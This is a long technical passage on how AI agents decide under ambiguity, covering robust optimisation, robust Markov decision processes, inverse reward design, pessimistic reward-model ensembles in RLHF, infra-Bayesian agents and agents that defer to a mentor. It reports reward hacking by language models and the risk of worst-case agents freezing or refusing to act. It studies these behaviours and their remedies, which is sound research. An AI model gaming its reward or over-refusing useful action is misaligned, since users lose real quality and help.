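*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) combines the penalty with a hard limit, as the variational model did for urn C. With θ at 10 and only the penalty, the chance of the good state falls to 0.31 and the value of A is −0.68. If the designer knows that at least 70% of the bank's programs are compatible, adding that limit raises the value to 2.54.

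### Choosing the radius

If the only problem is a small sample, statistics can supply the radius. Simeone gives a formula for total variation:

r = √[ (k·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n ],

where k is the number of possible states, n is the number of observations and δ is the acceptable probability that the set misses the true distribution. With two states and δ = 0.05, 100 observations give a radius of 0.148 and 1,000 give 0.047. If 90% of the observed programs were compatible, the worst case for A is 2.56 minutes with the smaller sample and 5.6 with the larger one. The agent would need about 493 observations before it chose A.

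In at least 95% of such samples, the set contains the true distribution, and the chosen action's average value is then at least its worst-case value. An agent that trusts its estimates doesn't have this guarantee. Simeone points out that with a large sample, an action's true value falls short of its estimated value about half the time. Picking the action with the highest estimate makes a shortfall more likely, because the highest estimate is often too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

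The radius in Simeone's formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kuhn and colleagues describe work by Blanchet and Shapiro showing that if the radius shrinks faster than this, the effect of the caution becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, and if it shrinks more slowly, the effect of the caution dominates.

None of this determines the radius for a distribution shift, because the formula applies only if the agent will act on programs from the same source as its data. With a million training programs, the formula gives a radius of about 0.0015 around 90%, but the bank's rate may still be 70%. To allow for a shift, the designers need other evidence. They could look at how much the rate varied among earlier customers. If it ranged from 78% to 95%, a radius of 0.12 would have covered all of them, though the bank may be unlike any earlier customer. Or they could start from the switching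 point and ask whether a fall of 6.7 percentage points is plausible, which is easier than saying exactly how large the shift might be.

Making the radius very large to be safe also has a drawback. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) explains that a set large enough to contain the true distribution may also contain many irrelevant ones, which make the worst case too pessimistic. With a radius of 0.9, the coding agent would prepare for a bank where every upgrade fails.

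### Shifts outside the set

Suppose the designers choose a radius of 0.05. The agent calculates that A is worth at least 5.5 minutes and upgrades every program. If only 60% of the bank's programs are compatible, A loses 2 minutes on average. The guarantee covers only distributions inside the set, and the agent cannot tell from the worst-case calculation that the real one lies outside.

The choice of distance can exclude some shifts, however large the radius. Suppose an upgrade at the bank can also delete customer records, losing 1,000 minutes, and that this never happened in training, so the nominal distribution gives deletion a probability of zero. Kuhn and colleagues note that a set based on relative entropy excludes every distribution that gives such an event a positive probability, because the relative entropy would be infinite. The agent would therefore ignore deletion at any finite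 radius.

Total variation does allow it. With a radius of 0.05, the worst case moves 5 percentage points of probability from successful upgrades to deletions, and A is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −43.5. But this works only if the designers have listed deletion as a possible outcome. Robust optimisation helps with ambiguity, but much less with the deep uncertainty of Benk and Sokol's hiker, who faced hazards nobody had listed.

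### Robust Markov decision processes

Many agents make a series of decisions, each affecting the next. A Markov decision process describes these decisions with a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward for each step, and the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

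In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities can be anything in a set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, often called nature, then picks the probabilities that are worst for it. The value v(s) of being in state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over π of min over P in Π_s of Σ_a π(a|s)·Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′)].

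Here Π_s is the set of possible transition probabilities out of s. The bracket contains the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state. An ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. To solve the robust version, a computer can start with any guess for v, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

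Suppose the coding agent handles one program a day with a discount factor of 0.9, and spends the day after any failed upgrade repairing the damage for no reward. If it always patches, its value on a working day is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If it always upgrades, its value v satisfies

v = p·(10 + 0.9v) + (1 − p)·(−20 + 0.9 × 0.9v),

because the day after a failure is worth only 0.9v. With p = 0.9 this gives about 64.2, so upgrading is better. The two policies are equally good when p is about 0.855. In the one-off choice the switch came at 0.833, so the lost day makes the agent more sensitive to a shift. A radius of 0.045 is now enough to change its choice.

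The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that nature chooses the probabilities separately in each state. Suppose an agent gets $100 in one state if it draws a red ball from urn C, which holds between 30 and 70 red balls. It then puts the ball back and moves to another state, where it gets $100 for drawing a black ball from the same urn. Ignoring the discount, the agent wins $100 in total on average whatever the urn contains, because one bet hedges the other. In a rectangular model, nature can choose 30 red balls in one state and 70 in the other, so the two bets together are worth only $60.

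Real shifts often affect many states at once, as the age of the bank's programs would. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this point, but also notes that the usual Bellman method, whose error shrinks at every step, isn't available without rectangularity. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can then be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A policy that is best from every known starting state may also not be best when the starting state is drawn at random, a difficulty related to dynamic inconsistency.

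Even with rectangularity, the shape of the set matters. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a state that gives no reward, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is which. If it has no memory, its best strategy is to toss a coin every time, which has a value of about 2.37 when γ is 0.9. If it can remember, it should toss a coin the first time and then always take the action it has learned leads to the reward, which has a value of about 4.29.

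But if the set also includes every probability in between, each action may work exactly half the time, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. Grand-Clément proves that when a rectangular set is convex and closed, some policy without memory is optimal, although it may have to choose at random. This makes the problem much easier to solve, but it also means that the worst-case value includes no benefit from learning.

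### When the objective is uncertain

An agent may know how the world works but not what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case planning to this problem. In its main example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through any lava in its way.

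Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants. If the true reward gives weights w to features such as grass and dirt, the probability that the designer writes down the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·E[w·φ]).

Here φ counts the features of the path the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. Since the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour there, so the written function gives no information about that weight.

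Suppose a shortcut through lava saves time worth 4 points, and a robot assigns equal probability to reward weights of −10, 0 and 10 for lava. The shortcut gains 4 points on average, so a robot that maximises its expected reward will take it. In the worst case it loses 6 points, so a robot that plans for the worst case will go round. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* draws a sample of possible weights and picks the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. It begins with a single probability distribution, as an SEU agent does, but then treats the sample as a credal set and ignores how likely each member is.

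The researchers tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In simple versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain and reliably avoided the lava. In harder versions, it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no indicator for lava, but it could still avoid lava when the designer's reward used those measurements directly. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

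The robot could look for the worst weights for a whole path or for each step separately. Going step by step is more pessimistic because a different reward function can be the worst at each step, as with a rectangular set. The step-by-step method still worked much better in the experiments. The researchers suspect that this is because the robot had only a limited sample of weights. To protect the robot over a whole path, a single set of weights in the sample has to give low reward to every dangerous kind of terrain.

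Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which path has the highest average, but it can change which path has the best worst case if the constant depends on the weights. If the robot sets the value of one action to zero under all weights, it will choose that action unless an alternative is better under every set of weights. Using staying still as the reference point therefore makes the robot very cautious. The average features of the training paths worked best in these tests, where the new maps resembled the old ones.

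Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also fails if none of the candidate reward functions is close to the true one, much as robust optimisation fails when the real shift lies outside the set.

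### Pessimism about reward models

Preference training for language models raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. The language model may learn to produce repetitive or wordy answers that score well but people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as decision-making with a wrong model. Reward hacking is also a distribution shift, because training moves the language model towards answers unlike those the raters compared.

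One remedy is to train several reward models and be pessimistic when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the multiplier formula covers the common ways of doing this. They replace the score r of an answer with

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the reward models. A very large β gives the mean score and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

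Suppose eight of ten reward models score one answer 8 and the other two score it 0. All ten score a duller answer 5, so its value is 5 for any β.

| β | Value of the disputed answer, exact formula | Mean minus variance/2β | Preferred answer, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6.4 | 6.4 | Disputed |
| 10 | 5.81 | 5.83 | Disputed |
| 2 | 3.08 | 3.56 | Duller |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −4.98 | Duller |

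β has the same role here as the radius had for the coding agent. The last row also shows a flaw in the variance rule, which can value an answer below the lowest score that any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend that rule for small groups of models, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score and a handful of models can't show the true shape of the distribution.

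Hahami and colleagues use, by default, the same β that keeps the language model close to its starting version in preference training, but they say a developer could set the two values separately.

Their paper is theoretical, but it draws on earlier experiments. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same for two common methods of using a reward model, but they also found that the models in a group can share faults. If all ten overrate long answers, their scores will be similar, so the penalty will be small and the language model can still exploit the error. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the group is too small or its members are too alike.

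The penalty works only if disagreement among the models reflects real ignorance. The usual training data record only which answer a rater preferred, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference can get the same label. Hahami and colleagues suggest keeping the strength of the preference in the data.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty differently. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when the language model is in use. The model writes several answers, and the method picks the one with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose representations in the reward model are unusual compared with those of answers from an earlier version of the language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both when the reward model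 is unsure and when human preferences are themselves uncertain. More data could resolve the reward model's uncertainty, but not disagreement between raters with different tastes.

### Robust training and the two urns

A system trained on a worst-case objective does not necessarily prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose the coding agent's designers train it to do as well as possible in the worst case when the chance of compatibility could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It learns to patch the old release. Someone then tells it that exactly 90% of the programs at a new company are compatible. A maxmin agent would now upgrade, because it knows the odds. The trained agent may go on patching, which would look like risk aversion, because it never had to distinguish a known 90% chance from an uncertain one.

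Its choices would also match those of an agent that knows the chance is 90%, and so faces no ambiguity, but judges each action by the average of its worst third of outcomes. For A, failures make up 30% of that third and successes the other 70%, so the agent values A at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, as the maxmin agent does when the chance may fall to 70%. Simeone shows that this measure, known as conditional value-at-risk, always equals a worst case over a set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same connection for a broader class of risk measures. A worst-case formula in a system's design therefore doesn't show whether the system is averse to risk or to ambiguity.

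The link is weaker still for a language model trained with pessimistic rewards. The training penalises answers whose quality is uncertain, which are not necessarily answers that recommend a bet with unknown probabilities. If ten reward models all gave 8 points to an answer that chose the unknown urn but gave different scores to one that chose the known urn, pessimism would push the language model towards the unknown urn. A researcher would have to measure a model's matching probabilities before and after such training to find out what it does to the model's attitude to ambiguity.

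The result is easier to predict when an agent does the worst-case calculation itself each time it acts. Given the two urns, it will choose as the maxmin agent does.

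## Agents that learn with sets of possible environments

Robust optimisation starts with a set of distributions that an engineer has chosen. An agent that learns while it acts also has to revise its beliefs as evidence comes in. The usual method is Bayesian. The agent begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each of many hypotheses about how its environment works, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour converge to the truth.

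An agent that is smaller than its world may have no such prior. A program can't hold an exact description of a world that contains the program itself, the computer it runs on, and people and other programs that may be trying to predict it. One of its hypotheses may be close enough, but not always. Suppose an agent predicts coin flips and assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads. If it starts with all chances equally likely, then after h heads in N flips it puts the chance of another head at (h + 1)/(N + 2). Suppose the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, then 16 heads, with each run twice as long as the last. After those 31 flips the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 flips are all tails. Those tails lower its estimate to 34%, but the next 64 flips are all heads. More data won't help, because none of the agent's hypotheses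 describes this pattern of runs.

### Hypotheses that leave something out

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that learn with sets of possible environments. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel proposed it in a series of posts that began in 2020, and Kosoy discussed it in an interview with Filan (2021). In this theory a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every tenth coin flip is heads includes every distribution in which that is true. An agent can learn this pattern and bet on every tenth flip without having any view about the other nine.

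The agent values a policy under each hypothesis by its worst case, as in maxmin expected utility. It can still have ordinary probabilities for the hypotheses themselves. With weights w₁ and w₂ on two sets Π₁ and Π₂, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = w₁·min E_p[U(π)] over p in Π₁ + w₂·min E_p[U(π)] over p in Π₂.

The agent therefore averages over what it can assign probabilities to and assumes the worst about the rest.

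### An update that remembers what didn't happen

Updating a set is harder than updating a single distribution. Suppose a machine is of type 1 or type 2, and the agent has no probability for either type. A fair coin flip determines whether the machine pays out automatically or the agent can press a button.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tails: automatic payment | $100 | $0 |
| Heads: agent presses left | $40 | $30 |
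| Heads: agent presses right | $0 | $60 |

Before the flip, a plan to press left is worth $70 on average if the machine is type 1 and $15 if it is type 2. A plan to press right is worth $50 on average for type 1 and $30 for type 2. Right has the better worst case, so the agent plans to press right. If the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only the payments still available, left guarantees $30 and right guarantees nothing. The agent therefore switches to left, although it has learned nothing about the machine's type.

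Kosoy and Appel avoid this reversal by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is a scale λ, the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has seen. The other is an offset b, the expected payoff from the branches that did not occur. The value of an action under that distribution is

λ·E[U] + b.

After heads, λ is ½ for both types, while b is $50 for type 1 and $0 for type 2. Left is worth $70 or $15 and right is worth $50 or $30, the same as before the flip, and the agent presses right. (A final step rescales the numbers without changing the ranking.) The scale λ matters when the distributions assign different probabilities to the evidence. If heads had only a 1% chance under type 2, the choice between the buttons would change the agent's value under type 2 by only 30 cents.

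With a single distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. If the set contains more than one distribution, the agent cannot update without knowing its payoffs and what it would have done after tails, so its beliefs are no longer separate from its goals.

### A bandit that may be an adversary

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues described the first working implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). They tested it mainly on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several slot-machine arms, each of which gives 1 point with some probability. When they gave the agent a single probability distribution, it made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

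In Aryal and colleagues' main test of ambiguity, an unknown mechanism sets new probabilities before every pull. It may change over time or work against the agent. The agent knows only that arm 1 gives a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per pull, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. The comparison agents were Bayesian, and each was certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, for example, always pulls arm 1.

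Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall from a policy that knows the true probabilities. Within the limits on the probabilities, the regret for arm 2 is between 0 and 0.3 points per pull, and is highest when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. The regret for arm 1 is between 0 and 0.5, and is highest when they are 0.3 and 0.8. Over 1,000 pulls, the infra-Bayesian agent, which pulls arm 2, can lose at most 300 points on average, while a Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior can lose 500. But the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that thought all permitted probabilities equally likely would also pull arm 2. Their result shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, which the limits don't determine.

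The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 has given higher rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive, then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. The same reasoning applies to urn C if someone refills it before every draw, but not if the mixture stays the same.

Even against an adversary, an agent can do better by using the evidence than by ignoring it. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits choose partly at random, and in the long run their average reward comes close to that of the best single arm, whatever the mechanism does. Here they would average at least about 0.4 points per pull, and more if arm 1 kept yielding more. Aryal and colleagues did not include such an algorithm in their comparison. An infra-Bayesian agent could also exploit arm 1 if it had a second hypothesis in which each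 arm's probability stays fixed. It could then try arm 1 occasionally and stop if the results were poor.

### Learning which arm to avoid

In another experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward more often. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 points when it pulls the arm that gives a reward more often. The reported scores imply a 1% chance of this loss on each pull, and 100 pulls in each run. The infra-Bayesian agent starts with even odds on which arm gives a reward more often, but does not assign a probability to whether the world is safe or risky.

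The agent's first pull is a guess. If it wins a point, there is a 70% chance that it has found the arm that gives points more often. In the worst case that arm is the trap, so the agent switches to the other one. It updates its beliefs about the arms in the ordinary Bayesian way, but uses them to avoid the arm that gives points more often.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
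|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior is right. The prior has to be very wrong for the infra-Bayesian agent to have this advantage. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10q points, where q is its probability that the world is risky. That value is below the other arm's 0.3 points whenever q is above 4%, so a Bayesian agent that started with even odds on a risky world would also avoid the trap.

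In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, which means it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It never learned that the world was safe, because only the arm it was avoiding could have provided that evidence.

These experiments are weak evidence about large systems because they have two arms, a few possible outcomes, and no actions that change the agent's later situation. Aryal and colleagues say that continuous states, large sets of hypotheses, and learned approximations such as neural networks remain open problems. The agents also received sets of possible environments that included the true one, so the experiments don't test the case that motivated the theory, in which the agent can't represent its environment exactly.

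Aryal and colleagues also applied their agent to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A transparent box always holds $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so the first choice is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice both above and below this threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the problem tested how it handles being predicted and involved no ambiguity.

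Theoretical work also suggests that worst-case agents can learn. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies bandits in which each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know. On every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. The agent's target is the best average reward it could guarantee if it knew all the sets. For certain classes of problem, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper bound on its regret relative to this target. Because regret is measured against a guarantee, trying another arm doesn't always add to it. If the best guarantee is 0.4 and the agent gets a reward of 0.6 from another arm, it has not fallen short of the target on that round, even if the adversary could have given it less.

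### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

A bad pull on an ordinary bandit loses a little reward, but an agent in the world may do damage that it can never repair. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this problem. It assigns a probability to each of many world-models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects models in descending order of probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models.

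Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. An untried shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.7 in the second and 0 in the third, while a familiar method is worth 0.6 in all three. A Bayesian agent values the shortcut at 0.79 and takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models, so the shortcut's worst case is 0.7 and the agent also takes it. With β = 0.97, it considers all three, so the worst case is 0 and the agent uses the familiar method.

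The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result. Take any event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of a bank's records. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

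1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c compares this with the prior probability of a "trap" model, which is identical to the true one until E happens and gives no reward ever after. Until then, both models predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can lower the trap model's probability relative to the true one. If β is high enough to keep the trap model under consideration, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

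Unlike robust optimisation, this protects against failures that the designers never listed. But the threshold β may have to be very close to 100%. With w = 1% and c = 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β = 99.995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model gains probability. If this raised w to 50%, a β of 99.75% would be enough.

The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, so they don't solve the problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses. The set of models must also be rich enough to include the trap versions, and no practical computer can consider that many models exactly. The performance results apply only in the long run and set no limit on how long the agent takes to become competent. The safety result doesn't cover events that have already happened, so if the mentor once deleted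 some records by mistake, the agent might do it again.

The agent explores less because it treats good unprecedented events the same way as bad ones. It may still outperform its mentor at familiar tasks. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. They argue informally that people often miss patterns that a 99% pessimistic agent would be sure enough to use, but they have no proof that it would outperform people in complex environments.

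### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

No agent can learn safely by trial and error alone if some errors are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. A mentor can tell it, but the agent has to know when to ask.

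*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes how an agent can use similarity between situations, rather than a prior over environments, to decide when to ask a mentor for help. Suppose the agent copies an action that the mentor chose in an earlier situation. The paper assumes that this changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations, an assumption called local generalisation. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, copying adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. If the distance is 5, the limit is 50 points, and the agent has good reason to ask. A coding agent could use this method to ask an engineer about the bank's oldest programs and handle the rest itself, provided that its measure of similarity took a program's age into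 account.

The agent in this model tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks accumulate. A 99.9% chance of safety per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero can face a situation where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, both their algorithm's rate of asking and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor fall to zero.

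The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states where some mistakes can't be undone. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor for help when its situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often. But the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The upper limit on total regret grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To cut the limit on average regret to a tenth, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps if n is 1, and 10²² times as many if n is 10.

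### Whether worst-case agents freeze

The main objection to designs like Kosoy's and Cohen and Hutter's is that an agent taking every possible disaster seriously may do nothing, or never try anything new, because almost any action could lead to one. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Infra-Bayesians reply that hopeless possibilities cancel out, because their worst case is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the coding agent gives 95% weight to a normal hypothesis, in which upgrading a library saves 7 minutes on average and patching it saves 5. The other 5% goes to the hypothesis that anything could happen, with a worst case of −1,000 minutes for either choice. Upgrading is then worth −43.35 minutes and patching −45.25, so the agent still upgrades.

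This works only if the disaster is equally possible after every action. If it can follow an upgrade but not a patch, upgrading is still worth −43.35, but patching is now worth 5. The agent would upgrade only if the disaster hypothesis had a weight below about 0.2%. So whether the agent acts or freezes depends on a weight the designers must choose, much as a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior.

A question on the forum LessWrong, *is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning*, raises the related worry that such an agent might have no reason to find out what people want, because new information could improve only its best case and never its worst. A small example suggests that a worst-case agent does value information when its hypotheses firmly connect the evidence to the truth. An agent must paint a door red or blue. The right colour earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and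 asking the owner takes away 1. Without asking, the agent can guarantee an average of at most 5, by tossing a coin. If the owner tells the truth in every environment that the agent considers possible, asking guarantees 9, so the agent asks. If the owner might lie, following the answer could leave it with −1, so it tosses the coin instead.

Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor, so that when every option looks terrible it asks for help instead of freezing. The mentor's actions show the agent possibilities it would not have tried alone. The mentor must be available, quick enough and competent, and the agent tends to discover only what the mentor is willing to try. As Plaut and colleagues explain, a 2019 result by Kosoy partly gets around this limit. If the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one, an agent can eventually do as well as possible, even if the mentor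 is usually mediocre. But that result assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses, so it doesn't cover an agent that can't represent its world.

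## Whether an AI system should be averse to ambiguity

Robust optimisers and infra-Bayesian agents are designed to avoid unknown probabilities. Their designers have taken a side in a dispute, going back to Savage and Ellsberg, over whether a rational agent may do this. Critics and defenders have both judged the matter by reflection. They count a choice as rational for an agent if the agent would still make it after someone explained its consequences without adding new information. An AI system's designers and users have to live with its choices, so they are the ones who would have to stand by those choices after such an explanation.

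### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was, so he should buy. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that this story better illustrates dominance, the principle that one should take an option that is better whatever happens. The story has only two options, while the sure-thing principle involves two pairs of options and requires that a payment shared by both options in each pair not affect the choice.

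The standard models of ambiguity aversion keep dominance but give up the sure-thing principle, under which a payment shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. When the odds are known, a shared payment raises the chance of winning by the same amount for both options. When they are unknown, it can also change how much the agent knows about its chances, as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. A defender of ambiguity aversion can therefore deny that the shared payment is irrelevant. Critics need an argument that doesn't assume the principle. Their main one concerns an agent that learns something between making a plan and carrying it out.

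### A plan the agent abandons

Take the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ticket pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, a referee says so, and the agent then bets on red or black for $100. A maxmin agent that treats every proportion as possible has these lowest chances of winning:

| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Before the draw | After hearing "not yellow" |
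|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, planning to bet on black is equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", which wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture, so the agent plans to bet on black. After the announcement, it applies Bayes' rule to each possible urn. If the urn has 60 black balls, the chance of red is 30/90, or 1/3. If it has none, the ball must be red. The worst-case chance of winning is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red instead.

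Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue from consequences like this that Ellsberg's choices are not rational. Their earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), shows how such a reversal can cost the agent money. Suppose the agent can take a plain "red or yellow" ticket for free, or pay $1 for the flexible ticket described above. It values the plain ticket at $33.33 and, because it plans to bet on black, the flexible one at $65.67, so it pays the dollar. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on red instead. It ends up with the same bet it could have had for free, and is $1 worse off whichever ball is drawn.

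An agent that foresees its own change of mind avoids this trap but turns down free information. If it listens to the referee, it will bet on red, which makes the arrangement worth $33.33. If it could commit to black and not listen, the arrangement would be worth $66.67. It would therefore pay up to about $33 to avoid hearing the referee. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare it to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the data.

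### Avoiding ambiguity that can only help

In Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, the evidence against ambiguity aversion takes another form. Their subjects drew two balls from an urn of red and blue balls, putting the first back before drawing again, and won $3 if the colours matched. If the share of red is p, the chance of a match is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

If two balls are drawn with replacement from an urn containing two colors, the chance that they match is exactly 50% when the colors are equally common and higher otherwise. An urn with 60 red balls out of 100 gives 52%, and one with 80 gives 68%. For a bet that the balls match, an unknown urn is therefore at least as good as a half-and-half one, whatever it contains.

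Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 people in the United States, a sample representative in age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed attention and consistency checks. On average, these subjects valued one draw from the known urn at $1.18, two draws from the known urn at $1.10 and two draws from the unknown urn at $1.01. The main result is that 54.9% valued one draw from the known urn above two draws from the unknown urn. But that comparison also reflects a dislike of two-draw gambles, which lowered the value of the known urn too. When both gambles used two draws, 44.6% still preferred the known urn.

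Most subjects seem to have understood that a lopsided urn is better. One group of 179 valued the gamble at $0.99 when the urn held 40 to 60 red balls, $1.32 when it held 60 to 100 and $2.08 when it held 95 to 100. It is harder to rule out that subjects may have ignored the fact that both balls came from the same urn, because they put about the same value on drawing the second ball from a separate unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus reply that this error alone wouldn't make the known urn better. That is right for someone who gives both urns the same probabilities, but a maxmin agent that made the error would have to allow for all red on the first draw and all blue on the second, with no chance of a match. A robust planner with a rectangular set makes the same error by construction, because it allows the unknown probabilities to change at each step.

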